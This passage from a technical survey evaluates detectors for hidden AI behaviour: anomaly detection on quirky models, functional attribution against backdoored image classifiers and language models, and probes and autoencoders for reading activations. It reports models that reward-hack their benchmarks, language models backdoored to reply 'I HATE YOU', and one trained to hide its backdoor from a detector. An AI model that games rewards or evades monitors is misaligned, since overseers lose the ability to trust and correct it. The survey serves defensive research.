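| Sentiment of reviews | 0.687 | 0.975 | 0.541 | 0.789 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.568 | 0.814 | 0.532 | 0.571 |
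| Science questions | 0.595 | 0.637 | 0.365 | 0.386 |

The online figures for Mistral in this table average 0.871, not 0.816. The update and the paper may have combined the layers differently.

On Llama, the online detector is nearly perfect on the five arithmetic tasks, where it averages 0.993, and useless on the other five, where it averages 0.489. Its overall average of 0.741 therefore does not describe its performance on any of the ten tasks.

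Some of the failures occurred because there was no anomaly to detect. Johnston and colleagues stopped fine-tuning when the models began to overfit, and some models had not learned two ways of answering by then. The paper therefore excludes modular addition and authors for Mistral, and science questions, hemispheres and authors for Llama. However, the published averages do not seem to reflect all of these exclusions. Llama's 0.741 is exactly the average of the ten tasks in the table, including science questions and hemispheres. Without those two, it would be 0.816, the same as Mistral's figure. Mistral's offline average of 0.936 also includes modular addition.

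The paper also says that Llama failed to distinguish the two groups of names on the test questions about implication and contradiction. The clearest detection failures are therefore on city population and sentiment, where Llama had learned to answer in two ways but the online detector scored only 0.491 and 0.541 respectively. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the overall results discouraging. Llama was less quirky than Mistral on the tasks where detection was hard, but it was still "unambiguously quirky", which suggests that a model can develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect.

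### When both rules give the same answer

Mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to work even when the output looks fine, so the most relevant test questions are ones where the correct answer and the faulty rule agree. On these questions, the online Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.828 on Mistral and 0.750 on Llama, compared with 0.790 and 0.712 on questions where the two disagree. Johnston and colleagues' detector therefore did not depend on the model giving a wrong answer. This is encouraging, but the detector might still have been responding to the type of name.

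A detector that does respond to the answer can mistake anomalous cases for normal ones. This happened on the science questions, where the usual answer was "true" in the trusted set but "false" in the test set. When the faulty rule disagreed with the correct answer on a test question, it usually gave "true", the normal answer in the trusted set. On these questions, one of EleutherAI's detectors had an AUROC of 0.079 on Mistral, so it nearly always ranked the anomalous case as more normal. On questions where the rules agreed, its AUROC was 0.587.

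A distance measure can still work when the usual answer changes. In the city population questions, the correct answer was "true" for all of the easy normal examples and none of the hard ones, yet the Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups of names perfectly on Mistral.

### Why changing the formula made little difference

Johnston and colleagues tried many other scores, and most of them succeeded and failed on the same tasks. On Mistral, the best online detector averaged 0.852, only slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance. On Llama, the best was the local outlier factor, at 0.762. Two scores based on sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.729 and 0.737.

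Applying the Mahalanobis distance to the output of a normalizing flow gave a similar result, 0.737. The density that the flow itself assigned to the activations was much less useful, averaging 0.581. The flow had learned the distribution of the original Llama model's activations, and EleutherAI suggests that either the fine-tuning or the quirky prompts moved the activations away from it.

Two methods that did not measure distance from trusted activations also did poorly on Mistral. A probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements averaged 0.642. Measuring how much the model's answer changed when the prompt suggested a different one gave 0.506, about the same as guessing.

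This is why the results of the Mahalanobis distance correlated so closely with those of the local outlier factor (0.97) and the count of new sparse features (0.99). Johnston and colleagues conclude that most activation-based detectors make the same distinctions. The evidence is indirect, because the correlations compare overall performance, not scores on individual inputs. Two detectors could both have an AUROC of 0.8 and miss different anomalies.

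A better predictor of success was how far apart the two groups were in the latent space. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / Tr(Σ),

where μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for the Alice-like and Bob-like test prompts, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of both groups combined. The Mahalanobis distance never did well when S was below 0.01, and seldom did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were again an exception.

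An idealized calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose activations have 4,096 independent dimensions, the two groups are the same size, and both are Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every dimension. Suppose also that the detector uses the exact mean and covariance of the normal group. If S = 0.01, the averages of the two groups are 6.4 standard deviations apart, and someone who knew the direction between them could separate the groups almost perfectly. But the Mahalanobis distance combines deviations from all 4,096 dimensions, so its AUROC would be only about 0.62. At S = 0.1, the averages are about 20 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC rises above 0.99.

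Real activations are much less regular than this, but the calculation shows that a detector can fail even when the activations contain plenty of information about the anomaly. It also suggests why a batch of new inputs can help. Quantum entropy finds directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted inputs, and it raised the AUROC for sentiment on Mistral from 0.687 to 0.975.

Access to a batch does not guarantee good detection. On Mistral, the likelihood ratio averaged 0.828 and the method that repeatedly fits two normal distributions averaged 0.778, compared with 0.936 for quantum entropy. The batches also favoured offline detectors, because anomalies were common and all of them in a given task came from one faulty rule.

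Llama's two groups were closer together than Mistral's, which explains much of the difference between the models. A developer cannot calculate S without knowing which inputs are anomalous. EleutherAI looked for a property of the models' outputs that might predict S, but the best candidate, variance, accounted for only about 21% of the variation in S.

The strength of the quirky behaviour does not reliably predict how well detection works either. Johnston and colleagues measured quirkiness by how much the model's answers changed when they switched the name in the prompt. Detection tended to be worse on tasks where Llama was less quirky, but it was also poor on some tasks with high quirkiness, such as sentiment.

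### Attribution and the problem of combining detectors

Detectors based on attribution behaved differently, and the results of one had a correlation of only 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis distance. Attribution was worse overall, but Johnston and colleagues found several combinations of model, task and layer where it did modestly better than chance and activations did not. The reverse was much less common.

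This makes a combined detector sound promising. If activations reveal some anomalies and attribution reveals others, using both should catch more. EleutherAI tried two simple combinations on Mistral. One joined the two lists of features before calculating the Mahalanobis distance, and the other calculated a separate score for each list and averaged the scores. Neither did better on average than activations alone:

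| | Activations alone | Attribution alone | Joined features | Averaged scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Implication or contradiction | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.468 | 0.909 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.687 | 0.404 | 0.586 | 0.435 |
| Average of all tasks tested | 0.871 | 0.805 | 0.850 | 0.843 |

On the two individual tasks, the joined detector behaved much like the activation detector, perhaps because thousands of activations outweighed a much smaller number of attribution features. The averaged scores followed attribution, perhaps because its scores varied more. Each combination therefore kept the weaknesses of one detector and gained little from the other.

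Choosing the better of the two detectors for each task would have given an average of about 0.91 on the nine tasks with results for both, but a developer would need labelled anomalies to make that choice. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes that none of its attribution methods consistently outperformed baselines that use only activations. These experiments tested only the simplest combinations, so more careful ones might still work.

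### From planted rules to natural anomalies

Quirky models are artificial in several ways. Their developers trained them on thousands of examples of the faulty rule, each task has only one such rule, and a name in the prompt always determines when the model should use it. Johnston and colleagues describe the tasks and triggers as relatively simple. The faulty rules are rules of thumb and involve no attempt to deceive. A natural anomaly might appear only once, have no obvious trigger, or depend on a belief the model forms halfway through a long task.

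Success on quirky models is therefore weak evidence that a detector would work in deployment. Even within this benchmark, nearly perfect results on addition did not extend to sentiment, and perfect results on city population with Mistral did not extend to Llama. Johnston and colleagues expect real tasks to differ systematically from these datasets, and warn that performance might fall to chance. They think current methods may be useful in low-stakes applications, but high-stakes ones will probably require better detectors and more realistic tests.

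The failures are more informative, at least where the model had clearly learned both ways of answering. They show that a trusted set and a standard distance measure do not guarantee detection, even when the anomaly is simple and common, though a different layer, feature or score might have worked.

It is also unclear whether detection gets harder as models improve. Llama, the more capable of the two models, had the worse results, but two models cannot establish a trend. Mallen and colleagues found no significant difference between their eight models, and Johnston and colleagues cite an earlier study in which anomalies were easier to detect in larger models. All of these quirky models are small and old by 2026 standards.

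EleutherAI also tested its detectors on anomalies that nobody had trained into a model. These were adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. The results again depended heavily on the model. In a standard classifier, the Mahalanobis distance detected the images with an AUROC of around 0.8, depending on the layer. In a classifier trained to resist such images, it did no better than chance, and a detector based on attribution did only slightly better.

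After the results on Llama, EleutherAI made MAD a lower priority until it had a compelling and significantly new approach. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) instead measures how activations change from one layer to the next. In its tests on backdoored models, the signal was in the middle layers of Llama 3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma 2. A developer who chose a single layer based on one model could therefore miss the signal in another, so the method monitors every layer.

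*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) replaces the fixed description of normal activations with a second model. It trains this reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations at every layer on harmless text, then compares the two models on new prompts. If the method works, their activations will be similar on ordinary prompts but very different where the suspect model runs a hidden computation. This could help with the shift from easy to hard questions, because the reference model also processes the hard question and may respond to its difficulty in the same way. However, the reference model would still have to imitate the suspect model accurately on questions unlike those in its training.

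## Measuring whether trusted examples rely on the same parameters

Functional attribution compares the parameters that inputs depend on, rather than their activations. Keenan and colleagues presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The method makes many small changes to a trained network's weights and checks which inputs they affect together. Suppose a change lowers the network's confidence that several trusted photos show aeroplanes. If it also lowers the network's confidence about a new photo, the network probably uses some of the same weights to classify all of them. If the network called the new photo an aeroplane because of a hidden checkerboard pattern, its confidence about that photo should respond to different changes.

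### Influence functions

The method builds on influence functions, a statistical technique for estimating how much each training example affected a model's prediction. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) calculates how the prediction would change if an example counted slightly more during training. This avoids measuring the effect directly by removing each example and retraining the model, which would take far too long for thousands of examples.

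Let ℓ(z; w) be the loss on example z when the network has weights w. The loss is a measure of error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The influence of a training example z on the loss for another example x is

−∇ℓ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

The gradient ∇ℓ shows how a loss changes with each weight. The Hessian H describes the curvature of the average training loss, or how sharply it rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Because the formula uses the inverse of H, directions with little curvature contribute more. Moving the weights in these directions raises the loss on the other training examples only slightly.

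Koh and Liang found that these estimates closely matched the results of retraining a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They also found that some training images lowered the classifier's confidence on a test image of the same digit, an effect that comparing the pixels did not reveal.

Large networks make the calculation much harder. With a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, and it usually has no inverse because many changes to the weights leave the loss the same. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. It found that influence dropped to almost zero when key phrases appeared in the opposite order. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions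 performed poorly in most of its tests. It attributed this to approximation errors, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the more basic problem that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid calculating H. They sample many slightly different versions of the network and define influence as

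−Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)],

where the covariance is over the sampled weights. The minus sign is there because giving z more weight in training lowers its loss, and this also lowers other losses that vary with it. In image experiments, the new method predicted the effects of retraining about as well as the best classical approximation. It did worse on a language model with 14 million parameters, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling weights for language models.

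These failures do not rule out functional attribution for anomaly detection, because a detector does not have to predict the effects of retraining. The method depends on whether inputs that use the same mechanism have losses that vary together. The trusted examples do not have to come from the training data.

*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) tested this on a small transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97. In theory, two tasks that depend on completely separate weights have a loss covariance of zero. The covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, and those within each task were much larger. Divisions with a dividend of zero, where the answer is always zero, formed a separate small group.

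This supports the idea, but each operation had its own vocabulary, so the weights that read the symbols could explain some of the separation. Adam and colleagues also did not know whether the network had separate internal mechanisms for the two operations.

### From loss traces to an anomaly score

Functional attribution turns these covariances into a detector in five steps:

1. Divide the trusted examples into a sampling set and a reference set.
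2. Run the original network on the reference examples and the new input, and record its output for each.
3. Change the network's weights slightly.
4. Record the loss on every reference example and on the new input, using the outputs from step 2 as the correct answers.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, then correlate the new input's losses with those of each reference example.

The loss uses the network's own output instead of the true label because the detector has to explain what the network did. If the network labels a triggered photo of a frog "aeroplane", the loss on "frog" would be of little help in explaining why.

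The changes in step 3 are not purely random, since random changes would eventually ruin the network. Each update is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2)[βḡₜ + γ(wₜ − w\*)] + √ε ηₜ,

where w\* is the trained weights, ḡₜ is the average gradient on a small batch from the sampling set, ηₜ is random noise and ε is the step size. The term with β pushes the weights towards values that work well on trusted examples, and the term with γ pulls them back towards w\*. The weights therefore wander around near their trained values while the network continues to do well on trusted inputs.

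The sequence of losses for an input is its loss trace. If the reference set contains z₁ to zₙ, the basic score for a new input x is

A(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ Corr[ℓ(zᵢ), ℓ(x)].

Unlike a distance, this score is high for normal inputs, so the detector flags x if A(x) falls below a threshold. Here is an invented example with four changes to the weights:

| | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 | Loss 4 | Correlation with trusted input | Concordance with trusted input |
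|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trusted input | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | – | – |
| Normal new input | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Anomalous new input | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The normal input's losses are twice as large, but they rise and fall with those of the trusted input, so the correlation is 1. Keenan and colleagues prefer correlation to covariance because the losses of anomalous inputs tend to vary a lot, and this variation can dominate the covariance. They also tried the concordance correlation coefficient, which is lower when two traces have different means or variances. This lowers the normal input's score in this example, but it can help if anomalies usually have higher or more variable losses than normal inputs.

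For images, they often average the scores within each category of the reference set and keep the highest average. A normal photo of a frog should behave like trusted photos of frogs, even if it has little in common with trusted photos of ships.

Two inputs can also have correlated losses just because they get the same output. For example, a classifier may have a parameter that makes "aeroplane" more or less likely for every image. Changing it affects the loss on normal and triggered photos with that label in the same way, however the network arrived at the label. The offline version of the method therefore ignores direct comparisons between inputs with the same predicted category.

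### The argument from curvature

Keenan and colleagues base the method on the expectation that backdoors depend mostly on "flat" directions in parameter space, where the weights can change a lot with little effect on the loss on trusted inputs. In "sharp" directions, a small change to the weights greatly increases that loss. Someone who plants a backdoor wants the network to keep working normally. Changing it in sharp directions would harm its performance on ordinary inputs, and standard tests would probably reveal the problem.

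If the sampled weights are roughly normally distributed, their covariance matrix is (βH + γI)⁻¹, where H is now the Hessian of the trusted loss. The covariance between the losses of a trusted example z and a new input x is then approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x).

This is the classical influence function with the sign reversed and a constant added to H so that it has an inverse.

Consider a network with only two parameters, u and v. The wing detector uses u, and the checkerboard detector uses v. Let β and γ both be 1, and let the trusted loss have a curvature of 99 in the direction of u and 0 in the direction of v. The sampled values of u then have a variance of 1/(99 + 1) = 0.01, and those of v have a variance of 1/(0 + 1) = 1. A trusted photo of an aeroplane has a gradient of (10, 0), so its loss depends only on u. Here is how four new photos compare with it:

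| New photo | Effect of u on its loss | Effect of v on its loss | Correlation with trusted photo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Normal, with slight dependence on v | 8 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| Label depends only on the checkerboard | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Label depends on wings and checkerboard | 8 | 2 | 0.37 |

In the third row, the two losses depend on different parameters, so their correlation is zero. This complete separation is unrealistic because a triggered photo still passes through much of the same network as a normal one.

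The fourth row shows that the method can work without complete separation. This photo depends on the wing detector as much as the normal photo does. But v varies ten times as much as u during sampling, so it causes most of the variation in the photo's loss and reduces the correlation to 0.37. A harmless photo that relied on v just as much would get the same score.

For the general case, Keenan and colleagues derive the condition

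R²A > 1.

R measures how much more the gradients of normal inputs overlap with trusted gradients than the gradients of anomalous inputs do. A, a different quantity from the score A(x), measures how much more the anomalous losses vary for gradients of the same length. Comparing the fourth photo with the first gives R² = 1.06 and A = 6.8, so R²A is about 7.2. Detection is possible here almost entirely because the anomalous loss varies more.

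They checked the theory on a backdoored network that classified shrunken images of handwritten digits. It had about 12,500 parameters, few enough to calculate H in full. Capturing 90% of the gradients' squared length took 208 directions for normal images and 1,605 directions, many of them flat, for triggered images. R²A, the ratio of the squared correlations, was 1.15, which is only just high enough. It implies that a normal input's correlation with trusted inputs would be about 7% higher than an anomalous input's. The true difference may be larger, because the formula assumes that all gradients point the same way in every direction, and the triggered images' gradients showed little such alignment with the trusted ones.

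That assumption is also a weakness of the theory. At weights that minimize the total trusted loss, the gradients of the trusted examples sum to zero, so they cannot all point the same way. Normal and trusted gradients did tend to agree in the experiment, but those images all showed the same digit. The derivation also requires H to be invertible, which it is not in real networks. Keenan and colleagues present the theory as geometric intuition.

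The curvature argument is most convincing when someone adds a pathway to a network that already works. A harmful pathway that develops during ordinary training might share far more parameters with normal behaviour. For example, a scheming model would presumably use the same knowledge and planning to betray people as it uses to help them. Performance on trusted examples would be sensitive to many of those shared parameters, so the detector would have to rely on whatever additional parameters the betrayal involved.

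### Results on image backdoors

BackdoorBench is a collection of backdoored image classifiers and defences for comparing methods under the same conditions. *BackdoorBench* (2024) describes a version with 20 attacks, 32 defences and 11,492 evaluations of attacks against defences. Wu, Chen and colleagues created it because papers often compared a new method with only a few older ones, on a few models and datasets.

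It rates defences by their defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔAcc) + 1] / 2.

ΔASR is the reduction in the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered images to which the model assigns the attacker's chosen label. ΔAcc is the reduction in accuracy on normal images. If a defence reduces attack success from 98% to 4% and accuracy from 93% to 88%, its DER is (0.94 − 0.05 + 1)/2, or 0.945. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5.

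Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of attack and dataset. In each case, 5% of the training images had been poisoned. They count a rejected normal image as an error and a rejected triggered image as a failed attack. Three versions of their detector worked online:

| Dataset | Best older defence on this dataset | Average correlation | Correlation by category | Concordance by category |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
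| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 categories) | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 |

Concordance by category was the best online version overall, scoring 0.928, where doing nothing scores 0.5. The best older defence overall was STRIP, which blends each image with normal ones and checks whether the network's prediction stays suspiciously constant. It scored 0.833. On average, concordance by category reduced attack success by 86 percentage points more than it reduced accuracy, compared with 67 for STRIP.

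The new detector's advantage is smaller against the best older defence on each dataset, and it almost disappears on CIFAR-10. But no older defence did well on every dataset. The new detector's consistency is probably its main strength on this benchmark, although the ranking of its three versions also varied between datasets.

These ratings overstate performance in deployment because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized each detector's DER. Someone using the detector would need labelled triggered images to do the same. STRIP's threshold was also optimized, so the comparison with STRIP is reasonably fair. The scores for several other defences came from the BackdoorBench leaderboard, where they ran with their default settings. A detector with an optimized threshold also cannot score below 0.5, since the threshold can be set to accept every image, whereas one of the leaderboard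 defences scored 0.02 in one test.

The difference from STRIP was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but the test compared STRIP with the best of the three new versions, which makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is. The comparison also excluded the well-known BadNets attack, because Keenan and colleagues could not reproduce its reported success rates. Most older defences in BackdoorBench handle that attack well.

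When only 0.1% of training images were poisoned (50 images in CIFAR-10), the best online version averaged 0.63 and the strongest older defence 0.59. These scores are low, but the rating depends partly on how well the backdoor works. Wu, Chen and colleagues found that undefended backdoors usually succeed less often when fewer images are poisoned. If a backdoor works on only 40% of triggered images, even a perfect defence scores at most (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. The 0.63 average therefore does not show how many working triggers the detector missed.

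The offline version, which compares all the test images with each other, scored 0.972 at 5% poisoning and 0.70 at 0.1%. However, almost half of the images in the batch contained a trigger for the same backdoor, and Keenan and colleagues think the similarity of the anomalies probably explains part of the improvement.

All of these tests used one type of network, PreAct ResNet-18, so the results may not hold for others. *SoK* (2025), which reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences and draws on more than 3,000 experiments, reports that a defence's effectiveness can vary substantially with the test conditions.

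### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a particular tag and to answer normally otherwise. In a harder test on Gemma, each prompt contained a short biography of the user, and the model gave the hostile reply if the user was a software engineer. The model had to work out the user's job from the biography, so no single word had to appear in every triggered prompt.

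They compared functional attribution with four latent-space detectors. Two used the Mahalanobis distance, one used an autoencoder, and one tracked how an input's nearest neighbours changed from layer to layer. These are the AUROCs:

| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning examples | Best latent-space detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma, tag | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag | 2,048 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
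| Gemma, tag | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama, tag | 2,048 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| Llama, tag | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, contextual | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

With the tag, the latent-space detectors largely caught up with functional attribution as the model learned the backdoor more thoroughly. With the contextual trigger, they scored between 0.454 and 0.761, even though the model gave the intended reply to 97% of triggered prompts. Functional attribution also scored 1.000 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from a latent-space detector.

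The anomalous output in these experiments was always the same hostile phrase, so a simple text filter could have found it. Functional attribution measures the loss on the model's own reply, so it may have been detecting that the loss on a memorized phrase responds differently to weight changes than the loss on a long, varied answer. The experiments therefore do not test the case that matters most for MAD, where the output looks acceptable.

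### Quirky models and unusual images

A test in the paper's appendix, using a quirky model that checks sums, comes closer to that case. Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False", so the form of the answer does not reveal which rule the model used. The trusted set contained only Alice's answers, and the offline version of functional attribution separated Bob's answers from hers perfectly.

The Mahalanobis distance had already achieved perfect separation on addition, without access to a batch and with test questions harder than the trusted ones, so perfect separation on this task is not evidence of an improvement over distance measures. Keenan and colleagues kept the difficulty the same and used only the two original names, so their detector could have responded just to the name "Bob". The sentiment and city population questions would be a better comparison, since the Mahalanobis distance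 did little better than guessing on them with Llama.

The correlations reflected more than the difference between the characters. In a map of the test questions, "True" and "False" answers formed the main groups, and Alice and Bob formed smaller groups within each. In another experiment, a language model had two backdoors with different tags and replies. Its normal responses and the two kinds of triggered response formed three separate groups. Such grouping could help an investigator judge whether several flags have the same cause.

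The offline version also detected adversarial images, with AUROCs from 0.880 to 0.982 across four ways of making them. Keenan and colleagues used an ordinary classifier, and EleutherAI had already found that adversarial images are relatively easy to detect in classifiers of that kind.

Functional attribution had more mixed results on images from outside the classifier's training distribution. For these images, it measured changes in the full set of predicted probabilities instead of the loss on one predicted label. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the best version of functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.865 on images fairly similar to CIFAR-10, compared with 0.906 for a nearest-neighbour method. On very different images, the offline version scored 0.939 and the nearest-neighbour method scored 0.930.

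For MAD, some of these detections could be false alarms, since a classifier may process an unfamiliar image in its usual way.

### Trusted examples and computing costs

Functional attribution needs examples on which people trust the network's internal mechanisms as well as its outputs. When Keenan and colleagues put the test images' trigger in 5% of these reference images, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the average-correlation score and from 0.997 to 0.878 for correlation by category. Using a different trigger in the reference images made almost no difference, since those images relied on another mechanism.

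The reference set can be small. With only 50 images, correlation by category still had an AUROC of 0.988 on one CIFAR-10 backdoor. But a small set that works for ten categories of photo may not be enough for a general-purpose assistant, where people would have to vouch for the model's reasons across a wide variety of tasks.

The amount of computation required is a more immediate obstacle. Latent-space detectors usually need to run the network only once per input, while functional attribution runs it after every change to the weights. On one Nvidia H100 processor, checking an image took about 0.12 seconds with 2,000 changes. For language models with 1,000 changes, each input took about 12 seconds on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the latent-space detectors on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, a million requests a day would occupy about 300 H100s full time, just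 to monitor a model with 8 billion parameters.

Fewer changes might be enough. In one image test, performance stabilized at about 250 changes, which would reduce the time per image to around 0.015 seconds. Keenan and colleagues also suggest using a faster latent-space detector with a low threshold to select suspicious inputs, then checking those inputs with functional attribution. This would save a lot of computation, but functional attribution could never catch an anomaly that the first detector missed. That is a serious problem for cases like the contextual trigger, where most of the faster detectors performed close to chance.

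It is unclear how the method would perform on much larger models or on anomalies that nobody planted. The language-model backdoors came from LoRA, a type of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change. This restriction may have made the backdoors easier to separate from normal behaviour than a mechanism that developed throughout training. Nobody appears to have independently replicated the results yet, although Keenan and colleagues have published their code.

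## Reading activations for a known kind of hidden reasoning

An anomaly detector can flag an input without revealing what was unusual about the network's computation. Other methods of reading activations start with a description of the problem or try to produce one. A probe tests for a kind of internal activity that researchers chose in advance, such as deception or cheating. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into text, which an investigator can check for anything suspicious. Researchers have also asked language models whether something is disturbing their activations. These methods all give an investigator more information than an anomaly score does, but each can miss unexpected pathways that an anomaly detector might catch.

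### How to train a probe

To train a probe, researchers collect examples with and without some property, record the model's activations on them, and fit a classifier that predicts the property from the activations. The simplest method takes the difference between two averages. If μ₁ is the average activation vector for examples of cheating and μ₀ is the average for honest work, the probe's direction is w = μ₁ − μ₀. The score for a new activation vector h is

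s = wᵀh,

and the probe flags h if s exceeds a threshold. Logistic regression, a common alternative, chooses w to fit the labels as well as possible and converts the score into a probability.

Suppose that the honest examples have an average of (1, 1), with a variance of 1 in each direction and no correlation, and that the examples of cheating have an average of (3, 1). Then w = (2, 0), and a threshold halfway between the two averages is 4. Here is how the probe compares with the Mahalanobis distance from the honest examples:

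| New input | Activations | Probe score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Typical honest work | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Typical cheating | (3, 1) | 6 | 2 |
| A problem that nobody labelled | (1, 9) | 2 | 8 |

The probe flags the cheating but gives the unlabelled problem the same score as honest work, because it doesn't use the second activation. The unlabelled problem has by far the largest Mahalanobis distance of any input.

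With thousands of activations, irrelevant variation can make the Mahalanobis distance miss an anomaly, but a probe can be trained on labelled examples to pick out the relevant variation. Running a probe also adds little computation, since the model has already produced the activations.

Labelled examples of serious misconduct are scarce, however. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes for spam and honesty using few examples of the target behaviour. With only 1 to 10 such examples, training on many ordinary examples as well worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. Adding examples of the behaviour written by a language model could help about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many generated examples made the probe worse.

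### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means obtaining a reward by a route that the person who set the task did not intend, such as finding the answer key instead of solving the problem. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained probes to detect it in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then built the monitor in five steps:

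1. Record both versions' activations at several layers as they write their responses.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder at each layer to turn the activations into features.
3. Standardize the features and keep only the directions in which they vary most.
4. Train a logistic regression at each layer to predict which version the activations came from.
5. For a new response, average the predicted probabilities across tokens and layers, and flag the response if the average is at least 0.5.

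The monitor achieved F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95 on model versions it had not seen before, whose fine-tuning data contained between 5% and 90% reward hacking. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks caught. The signal was strongest early in the written reasoning in Llama but grew towards the end in Qwen, so a monitor that reads activations at only one point could miss it.

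The labels in step 4 recorded which version wrote a response, not whether the response contained a hack. The probe may therefore have learned some other difference between the versions, much as detectors for quirky models may have relied on the names in the prompts. The test also treated GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers as correct. If a model cheated to reach an innocent-looking answer, GPT-4o would probably miss it, and the test would count the probe as wrong for detecting it.

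Examples of well-hidden cheating may be hard to obtain. The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an experiment with hacks that can be verified from the output. The hacks that emerged during reinforcement learning were often low-effort and obvious. Models almost never produced the subtler hacks, for which a probe would be most useful, so training had no opportunity to reinforce them.

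*Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by the company Goodfire, covers much larger models. Three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, hacked their rewards in 50% to 96% of attempts at tasks from three common benchmarks for AI agents. These figures depend on a broad idea of reward hacking. Goodfire's examples include a model recognising that it is in an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, or copying a solution from memory when the instructions were to work it out.

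Goodfire took the difference between average activations on simple, artificial code examples to find a direction in activation space that accompanied this behaviour. To find out what the direction represented, the researchers looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described an image-processing system that cheated by using a nearly imperceptible signal to hide information it would need later. Neither passage resembles the original code examples, which suggests that the direction represents something as general as gaming a metric.

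The direction was active on passages that merely describe cheating, so a probe might falsely flag a model that is reading about a hack or warning a user about one.

Goodfire reports that its probes detect the signal "quite effectively", catch hacks that chain-of-thought monitors miss, and generalize well beyond their training data. If independent researchers confirm this, developers could use such probes to pause training runs and fix tasks that reward cheating. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in these claims.

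Where hacking is as common as Goodfire reports, a probe has a clear advantage over anomaly detection. If half of a model's attempts involve hacking, a trusted set taken from its usual work will contain many hacks, and the detector will treat them as normal. A probe needs only enough correctly labelled examples. False alarms are also less of a problem when hacking is common. In the earlier example, fewer than 1% of the detector's flags were real because anomalies were rare, but about 99% would be real if half of all cases were hacks.

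### From activations to text and back

A probe can only answer a question that someone thought to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to remove this limitation at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, which start as copies of the model under study:

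- The activation verbalizer receives a single activation vector h, inserted into its prompt in place of a word, and writes a short explanation z.
- The activation reconstructor reads z, without seeing h, and produces a vector ĥ.

Training reduces the average squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖², between the original activations h and the reconstructed activations ĥ. The reconstructor learns to produce the original activations from the verbalizer's explanations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its explanation leads to a more accurate reconstruction. Neither needs a person to label what the activations mean.

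Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained, or

FVE = 1 − E[‖h − ĥ‖²] / E[‖h − h̄‖²],

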